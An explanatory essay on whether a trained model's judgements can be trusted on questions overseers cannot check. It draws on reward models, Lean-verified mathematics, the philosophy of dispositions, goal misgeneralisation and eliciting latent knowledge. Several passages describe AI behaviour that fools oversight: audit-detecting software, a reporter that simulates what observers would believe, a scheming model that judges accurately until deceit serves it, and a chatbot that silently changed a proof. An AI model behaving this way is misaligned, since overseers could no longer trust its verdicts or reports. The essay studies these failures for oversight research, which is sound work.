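# Whether a trained model's judgements can be trusted where nobody can check them

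## What puts a model's judgement beyond oversight?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. Companies sell these models as assistants, and people ask them for judgements, such as whether a contract is fair, a proof is correct, or an experiment supports its conclusion. A *verdict* is the model's answer to such a question, as distinct from the reasons the model gives for it and the process that produced it.

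Developers train and test models mostly on questions whose answers someone can check. The *overseer* is the person or process that checks the answers and supplies the feedback. The *audited domain* is the set of questions on which overseers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Users also ask questions from the *unaudited domain*, where no overseer can tell the difference at the time they must act, and the model answers those just as fluently.

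### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, to give a higher probability to the piece of text that actually came next. Nobody grades the model's output at this stage. The algorithm scores only how well the model predicts the actual text, so a model that predicts well should continue a page of confident medical nonsense with more of the same.

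The next stage is human feedback, in which people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. There are far too few of them to grade everything a model writes, so the developer trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score. Usually, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a lead of two points means about an 88% chance. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The overseers judge only the original comparisons, and the rest of the process relies on predictions of what they would have liked. If they could not see an error in an answer, their choices would not teach the reward model to penalise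 it.

For some tasks the developer can replace the reward model with a program that compares a final number with an answer key or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Overseers are still involved, because they write the key and the tests beforehand. Before release, they also evaluate the finished model and decide whether to ship it. At each of these points, a person, or a program that a person wrote, has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

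### Five ways a question can escape checking

Sometimes the work is too complex. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, describes the difficulty in terms of ground truth, the known right answers against which one scores a model. Reviewers who can follow what a model did can get ground truth and fix what they find. Reviewers of a system smarter than themselves can't do so reliably, because the flaws may be too subtle for them to catch. The essay adds that people could still follow the models of its day. In mathematics that already looks dated. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published hundreds of machine-written solutions to open problems, and Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tells in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) of a senior colleague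 who found one of his favourite problems among them and could make no sense of the paper. (Part of the trouble may have been bad writing rather than depth.)

Other questions can't be answered until after a decision has to be made. A model that advises on a nuclear waste site may have to predict whether the rock will stay sealed for ten thousand years, but the regulator has to grant or refuse the licence now.

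Some tests of a model's judgement may be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but could kill the patient if it doesn't. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. Commercial tasks often let developers move from safe to direct feedback in steps. For example, a developer can train a trading model on a virtual wallet first and a real one later. There may be no similarly gradual way to find out whether a very powerful AI system would turn on people, which is one of the worries about handing AI safety research over to AI.

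A model's judgement is also hard to check when experts disagree. Two competent readers of the same small clinical trial might disagree about whether it justifies a change in treatment or a bigger trial is needed first. One of them is probably closer to the truth, but no expert's opinion can settle which, so a developer who needs a training label has to pick a side or average their answers. Even when experts agree, they can be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were when they widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves.

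Finally, there may be no agreed fact to check a judgement against. For example, philosophers disagree about whether it is worse to let one person die or to let a million people suffer a bad headache, and also about whether that question has a right answer. Neither waiting nor a safer experiment helps in such cases.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, sort tasks differently, from crisp to fuzzy. *Crisp* tasks have clear criteria for success, meaning that people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. *Fuzzy* tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

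Fuzziness alone does little to prevent oversight. Nobody can write down an exact rule for when a photograph contains a bus, but almost anyone can tell by looking, so a developer can collect millions of good labels. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Averaging over more reviewers removes most random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias the reviewers share, such as a preference for reports with tidy graphs. Training may then teach the model to use tidy graphs as a stand-in, or *proxy*, for quality.

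Science has long progressed despite flawed judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues credit to iteration, where people build on an idea, it fails, and they revise it. Physicists abandoned the aether because Michelson and Morley could run an experiment in 1887 and because Einstein had a better theory in 1905. Iteration works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. It also takes time and the freedom to be wrong in the meantime, so it does little to help someone who must act on a judgement today.

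Tasks with a clear standard of correctness can go unchecked too. Mathematical proof is the usual example of such a task, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which discusses ten research-level problems the company gave to an internal model, concedes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A specialised result may have only a handful of suitable reviewers, and they have other work to do.

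### Trusting a proof and trusting its author

Mathematicians can get around this shortage with proof assistants, which are programs that check an argument, written in a formal language, step by step against fixed rules of logic. The best known is currently Lean. If a Lean file compiles with no extra axioms and without the keyword "sorry" (which lets an author skip a step), then the theorem stated in the file holds, whether the author was a Fields medallist or a model that was guessing. A reader can trust that output without having any opinion of its producer. Without such a check, a person who accepts an answer they can't follow is trusting the producer, based on its record, its training or whatever else they know about it.

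OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained both sorts of output. It consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and acknowledged that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

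OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae, following Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the issues.

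Checking since then has been piecemeal. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, lists headline proofs that it did not check independently, including one on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. It also lists manuscripts that depend on other unverified manuscripts; a single sign error invalidated three papers through such dependence. At the end of November, Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the rest have survived an expert's reading.

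thezvi takes the tiny share of errors found, three out of 722, as a good sign, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more if the model's own verification were poor. That is a fair reason to trust the producer, but the count includes only errors that somebody has found in papers that somebody has read. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a separate check, in which a tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions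 survived revision, so they were more reliable than the arguments originally given for them.

A Lean proof can compile even when the written argument it was translated from is wrong, so compilation is not a reliable check on that argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid formal proof without saying that it had changed the argument.

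They found similar mismatches in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves a weaker result. This mismatch is probably not fatal. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

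Someone also has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem, and people quite often get this wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated the main statements of 50 papers by hand and reviewed them, but AI audits still found mistakes in 11 of the translations. A larger repository of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 such corrections by early October. Publicity can also misdescribe a formal result. A critic argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's later result in quantum physics, released with Lean code, is of a weaker type that the official prize problem explicitly excludes. If the critic is right, the mistake is in the press release, and no proof checker would have caught it.

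Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims verified in Lean, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, because he does not *know* that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He has a point about knowledge, but Lean is a public program that anyone can rerun, so it is much easier to vouch for than the judgement of an unreleased model.

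### A referee for research reports

Most verdicts can't be checked by a tool like Lean. Suppose that a funding agency commissions a referee model to read research reports and judge whether the evidence in each one supports its conclusion. The agency has 1,000 reports that experts can check by going back to the data and rerunning the analysis. The experts label each report "supported" or "not supported". The developer trains the referee on these reports, rewarding it when its verdict matches the label, until it agrees with the experts nearly every time.

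Then the agency uses the referee on reports that nobody can check. Some run to thousands of pages of machine-written analysis, and others make claims that would take forty years to test. The verdicts are still "supported" or "not supported", but there are no expert labels to check them against, and no program can certify that a report supports its conclusion. The agency has to decide whether to trust the referee itself.

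Models already do some refereeing, with mixed results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted for a conjecture in representation theory. OSVerify caught a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then caught another error that invalidated the proof. When Lee asked a ChatGPT model about one of the high-profile October results, it instead dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow the mathematics can't tell whether that dismissal was sound.

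Bowkis and colleagues see two main candidate approaches to training models on tasks where human approval doesn't indicate correctness. The developer can train on easier tasks and rely on the skill to carry over, as the agency has done. Or the developer can strengthen the overseers through *scalable oversight*, which covers methods that help them judge work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having two models debate it or by breaking it into smaller pieces. Researchers test these methods by *sandwiching*, in which judges who know less than the model use the method and experts who know the answers score the result. The agency could do this with its 1,000 reports by hiding the labels, asking undergraduates to judge the reports with a model's help, and comparing their verdicts with those of the experts. It could not do the same with the thousand-page reports, because it has no labels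 for them.

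## How does a disposition to judge correctly differ from a learned proxy?

The agency has the referee's verdicts on 1,000 reports, but it needs to know how the referee would respond to other reports. That depends on the referee's *dispositions*, which is what philosophers call stable tendencies to respond in certain ways across a range of conditions, including conditions that have never arisen. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, the referee might be disposed to judge thousand-page reports correctly before it has seen one, or it might lack that disposition despite its excellent record.

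### Finks, masks and mimics

On the obvious definition, called the *simple conditional analysis*, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way were the stimulus to occur. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the supporters of this analysis. If the analysis were right, overseers could test for any disposition by applying the stimulus and watching what happened.

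C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that detects an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis wrongly counts it as live. The device can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead on contact. David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit breaker does much the same thing.

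A *fink* changes the disposition itself when the test begins. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so a fink is more likely to be in the system around it. For example, a company's software might detect audit questions and send them to a larger, better model. The tests would then measure that model instead of the poor referee that the agency will use every day. Volkswagen's diesel cars had similar software, which turned on the full emissions controls when it detected a laboratory test.

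A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. Mark Johnston's example is a fragile glass inside protective packing, which wouldn't break if someone struck it. Alexander Bird's is a poison taken with its antidote. A leading prompt can mask a model's tendency to judge correctly in the same way. The referee might notice that a study's sample is too small when asked neutrally, but answer "supported" when the request opens by saying that the agency's director loves the study. Its weights are the same in both cases, and whatever lets it notice small samples is still there.

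Calling a disposition "masked" can become an excuse, though. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird consider a puzzle from Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke about what makes it true that someone is following one rule, such as addition, and not another that gives the same answers so far. They reject the answer that the person is disposed to add and that other tendencies mask this disposition whenever the person makes a mistake, because some of those tendencies are fairly permanent and belong to the person. Much the same applies to the referee, since the prompt comes from outside but the readiness to give way is in the weights. It seems fair to call the referee's disposition to judge correctly "masked" if it gives way only to rare and extreme flattery, but it is a poor judge if it gives way whenever users reveal what they hope to hear, because they often do.

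A *mimic* produces the behaviour without the disposition. Lewis's example, which he credits to Daniel Nolan, is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish isn't fragile, even though it would end up broken if struck.

Good behaviour that appears only under audit mimics a disposition to judge well. For example, all 1,000 checkable reports may have come with data files, and the referee may examine evidence carefully only when there is a data file. This is only loosely like the styrofoam case, because the quirk is inside the referee, which really does have a narrower disposition to judge reports with data files well. A closer match would be a separate statistics program that corrected the referee's verdicts before anyone saw them. Lewis describes a similar case in which Willie, a weakling and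 a pacifist, is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis insists that the dangerous disposition is the brother's. In the same way, the audit would have tested the program rather than the referee, so it would not show how well the referee judges thousand-page reports if the program can't read them.

Lewis repaired the analysis by adding a cause inside the object. Roughly, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with the blow to cause it to break, provided the glass kept the property long enough. This deals with finks, which add or remove the property. Bird replied that the analysis fails for masks, since a glass wrapped in packing keeps its structure and still doesn't break when struck. Lewis's answer was to describe the stimulus more carefully, so that a poison is something that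 kills when taken *without* its antidote.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead hold that an object has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. Context helps to decide what proportion is suitable. The packed glass counts as fragile because glasses like it break in most of the ways someone might strike them. Their account also allows for degrees, so one referee can be more disposed to judge correctly than another. But nobody has a good way to weigh infinitely many possible cases against one another.

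### Target and proxy

*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no analysis in terms of conditionals handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and uses causal models instead, in which variables influence one another along specified paths. Causal thinking is also useful for analysing the referee, because the agency wants to know which feature of a report the referee's verdicts depend on.

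Let T be the *target*, the feature the developer wants the verdict to depend on, and let P be a *proxy*, a different feature that agrees with T on every audited question. For the referee, T is whether the report's evidence supports its conclusion. P could be whether experts would find the report convincing after examining it as well as they could. T and P agree on the audited reports because experts judge those reports correctly.

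The referee *tracks T* if its verdict changes when T varies and P stays fixed. It *tracks P* if its verdict changes when P varies and T stays fixed. Two referees, one of each kind, would give these verdicts:

| | Convincing to experts | Unconvincing to experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound report** | Both answer "supported" | **Disagreement case:** the T-tracker answers "supported", the P-tracker "not supported" |
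| **Unsound report** | **Disagreement case:** the T-tracker answers "not supported", the P-tracker "supported" | Both answer "not supported" |

A *disagreement case* is a question on which the target and a suspected proxy give different answers. If the target is whether a report is sound and the proxy is whether it convinces reviewers, one such case might be a sound report that fails to convince them because it uses a correct method they haven't met before. Another might be an unsound report that convinces them with clean graphs and careful prose, despite a mistake on page 600 in how the analysts merged two datasets. A model that learned the proxy would accept the unsound report, which could put a useless treatment into hospitals. It would also reject the sound one, and the discovery would be lost, probably without anyone ever finding out.

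Each referee in the table tracks a single property. A rule based only on soundness and convincingness assigns one of two verdicts to each of four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Only four of them give the correct verdict in both audited cells: the T-tracker, the P-tracker, a strict rule that approves a report only if it is both sound and convincing, and a lenient rule that approves it if it is either. The strict referee never passes an unsound report, but it rejects sound ones that experts would find unconvincing. The lenient referee never rejects a sound report, but it passes unsound ones that experts would find convincing.

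Real models are less consistent than this, so it helps to compare rates. Suppose a referee answers "supported" for 95% of sound, convincing reports and 4% of unsound, unconvincing ones. It is right about 95% of the time on the audited reports. Suppose it also answers "supported" for 90% of unsound reports that experts find convincing and 10% of sound reports that they don't. Its answers then depend almost entirely on what experts find convincing. Whether a report is convincing changes the rate of "supported" answers by 85 or 86 percentage points when soundness is held fixed, compared with 5 or 6 points for soundness when convincingness is held fixed.

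This definition has a practical limit, because the referee's verdict can depend only on the material it receives. A change in soundness that doesn't affect that material can't change the verdict. If the laboratory invented its data and the numbers look exactly like real ones, no reader of the report could tell, however good their judgement. A fair test therefore has to vary T through evidence that the referee can see but the experts would miss.

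### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The clearest early demonstrations of a learned proxy come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents (programs that choose actions). In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

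That left open whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. To find out, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them, so two parts of one agent had learned different proxies.

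They found similar failures in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent kept going to the corner after the researchers moved the cheese.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem (89% of the time). Nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape was the point.
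- In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect keys that it couldn't use, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the ones displayed in its own inventory.

The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Their formal test distinguishes this from breaking down. In a simple grid maze, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that the agent's behaviour was goal-directed when it went competently to the goal's old location, and only about 0.07 when it got stuck.

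In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. On their account, a model misgeneralises if, in a new setting, it has the abilities the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a model as having an ability if a little extra tuning would bring it out, and they don't assume that the model represents a goal internally. A referee could therefore have the ability to find the mistake on page 600 and still be disposed to pass the report.

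One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a very bad order, it kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It did so even though its inputs included a correct reward signal and its rewards were falling.

They also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which the computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example had contained questions to the user, and Gopher behaved as though asking at least one were part of the task.

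Shah and colleagues' other language-model example may not be goal misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred this kind of answer, in which case the model learned what they rewarded. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. They also warn that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

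A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the referee's situation, though its example is theoretical. A model learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It is then given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label were equally good policies in training, but they give different answers on the new code. The paper calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training condition.

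Disagreement cases in training can help to remove the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. For the agency, 2% would be 20 of its 1,000 reports. The amount needed seems to vary, however. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner of the maze, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They also knew which proxy they had to make unreliable. The agency could take a sound report, plant an error deep in the analysis and label the result "not supported", but this would help only with proxies that somebody had thought of.

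*CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another approach. Its agent kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward there, and generalised correctly to the coin. The result supports the training method. But exposure to the new levels changed the agent, as the electro-fink changes the wire, so the result doesn't show that the agent would have generalised correctly as it was when its original training ended.

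### Is every disposition a proxy?

A sceptic might say that the difference between target and proxy disappears on close inspection, because anything that seems to track T may turn out to track some P that usually goes with it. The CoinRun agent, if trained with coins everywhere, will go to coins, but it may be responding to a certain pattern of yellow pixels, in which case it would go to a picture of a coin just as readily. Human experts rely on cues as well. A good statistician has learned what trustworthy data tend to look like, and a sufficiently clever fraud could fool her.

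I think the sceptic's observation is right but harmless.

The agency needs a referee whose proxy agrees with soundness on the reports the agency will actually receive, not on every conceivable report. Carlsmith makes a similar point about honesty in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. An AI might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still be honest enough in the cases that matter.

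A claim that a model tracks the target is incomplete without the range of conditions under which it does so. In everyday speech, people often leave the range of a disposition unstated. When they call arsenic poisonous, they usually mean poisonous to humans, and they don't need to know what it does to every other organism.

Stating the range is harder for a model's judgement. Carlsmith adds that the cases where fine differences between concepts matter most tend to be edge cases, which call for a closer match with the human concept. The range can also shift. Suppose 20 of the next 1,000 reports are disagreement cases. A pure P-tracker would get the other 980 right, and the agency might reasonably settle for that. Then authors learn what the referee accepts, take 150 unsound reports that experts would once have rejected, and polish them until they are convincing. The referee's disposition hasn't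 changed, but it now gets 170 reports wrong because the proxy fails on the polished ones too.

### Reliability, honesty and good aims

A referee is *reliable* if its verdicts are mostly true across the relevant range. Reliability is different from honesty. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer given the model's own beliefs. In one of their examples, a weather-reporting AI relies on a station whose wind gauge is stuck at "no wind". If the AI doesn't know about the fault and reports a calm day during a gale, its answer is honest but false.

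A model can also give a true answer dishonestly. For example, it might wrongly believe that a report is sound but answer "not supported" because it correctly predicts that experts will reject the report. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. If the agent is less capable or less informed than that, an overseer who rewards true answers may be rewarding something other than honesty.

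Judging correctly is also separate from having good aims. InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting could have been accurate and honest but still harmful, and a well-meaning referee could be bad at statistics. A *scheming* model, one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, would have good reason to judge accurately for as long as accuracy kept it in use. Such a model might give the agency good verdicts for years, until a false verdict on some report served its objective.

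### What makes a judge reliable?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a belief is justified simply because it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that it is, a view called *process reliabilism*. On this view, the believer doesn't have to know how the process works, so a referee that couldn't explain its verdicts might still be a good judge. The standard difficulty is the *generality problem*. Any one verdict comes from "judging research reports", "judging short reports with data files" and countless other processes, each with its own success rate, and someone has to choose which rate counts. For the agency, that choice depends on which reports it needs to trust the referee to judge.

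Goldman also popularized the example of Henry, who identifies barns by how they look from the road. He will be right every time in most places, but the same method fails badly in a district full of barn façades, which are painted fronts with nothing behind them. Façades are Henry's disagreement cases, and he would never have seen one in a lifetime of driving through ordinary countryside.

Virtue epistemologists also ask whether a judge gets things right *because* of its competence. Ernest Sosa compares belief to archery. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. A P-tracking referee is in a similar position on the audited reports. It may be very good at predicting experts, but its verdicts are true because the experts were right. Linda Zagzebski requires more than competence, since she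 thinks an intellectual virtue also involves a motivation to reach the truth. It is unclear whether a language model has any such motivation, but the agency doesn't need it to if the referee's competence covers the reports in question.

Laurence BonJour's objection to reliabilism poses a harder problem for the agency. He imagined Norman, a man with a completely reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence for or against his having it. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argued that the belief is still irrational from Norman's point of view, since he has no reason to think it true. The agency would be in much the same position with a referee that reliably judged whether thousand-page reports were sound, because it would not yet have grounds for relying on the referee's verdicts.

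## Can a good record on checkable questions show which of the two was learned?

A nearly perfect record can't show which of the two the referee learned, because a referee that tracked what experts find convincing would have the same record. Philosophers noticed long before neural networks existed that a run of successes always fits more than one explanation. The record would still be the agency's most obvious reason to rely on the referee, since people trust doctors and weather forecasters with much weaker records.

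### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in 1955. He called a thing *grue* if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the first one dug up after the date will be blue. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman replied that this depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its reverse, "bleen", would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. He concluded that people expect green emeralds because they have used "green" successfully in past predictions, not because the emeralds examined so far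 are better evidence for green than for grue. A referee could likewise have learned to approve short reports if they are sound and thousand-page reports if they are convincing.

Saul Kripke's version, which he drew from Wittgenstein and published in 1982, is about rules. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both rules. It doesn't help if she remembers learning to count two heaps together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke was asking whether there is any fact about which rule she follows, which is a deeper question than how to find out. The agency doesn't need to answer it, because the referee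 will give some verdict on each thousand-page report either way, and the agency wants to know whether that verdict will be right.

Nobody seriously suspects a colleague of quadding. People have similar brains and learned arithmetic in similar ways, so they tend to apply it to new cases in similar ways. A language model doesn't have a human brain and wasn't taught as a child, so we have less reason to assume it will carry on as we do.

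### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the puzzle into an engineering problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted footage people would like. Most sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the footage alone. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can look as good as one that stops a thief.

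The predictor must in some sense have calculated that the camera would show a false picture, or it could not have predicted the picture. So the developer adds a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developer trains the reporter on simple scenes in which people are sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

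Two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's calculations into human terms. For example, if the predictor kept a record of what is at every point in space, the translator would search those points for the diamond and answer "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* ignores most of the predictor's calculations. It works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer. People judge the simple scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and training favours neither. (If the people who label the scenes sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.) When a thief leaves a perfect fake behind, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

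A referee that tracks what experts find convincing is a human simulator. A direct translator reports what the model believes, which may be wrong, so it is not quite the same as a referee that tracks soundness. But it would at least report the mistake on page 600 if the model had detected it.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method could produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely, as long as it is possible.

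One idea is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching, then train the reporter on labels from the operator, who knows what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated the observers would get the answer wrong, and training would correct it. This is like the agency planting errors in research reports. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter makes no mistakes in training but still misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows. AI assistants would help people recognise more attacks, but a predictor may learn things from raw data far more efficiently than any assistant can explain them, in which case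 people would still miss some attacks.

Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's work. The human simulator needs the finished footage, whereas the direct translator can read the diamond's location from an earlier stage. The counterexample is a robber who hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has hacked the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, before it is settled whether he will take it. A reporter penalised for relying on late stages could answer "safe" at that point.

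The Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault example, later offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in prizes. One winning strategy uses a series of thefts in which the robber raises a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, whereas the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such sudden switches. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny internal change that reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then switch suddenly too.

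These counterexamples show that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that the simplest method would work, because translating information already in the predictor may be the most natural way to answer. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some method works even in the worst case.

### A proof about training

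Friedl and colleagues use definitions and a proof instead of the stories. They draw the training situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a chart in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some points on the chart stand for facts about the world, one for the model's decision, and one for its *utility*, the score that training rewards. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the model has access to that fact when it answers.

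The running example is a weather-reporting AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions. Sunshine affects the measurements, but no instrument records it. A variable is *observable* for someone who has direct access to it when deciding, and *latent* for everyone else. Sunshine is latent for both the AI and its developers, so the developers can check the AI's answers about rainfall against the record, but not its answers about sunshine. The chart therefore can't have an arrow from sunshine to the score.

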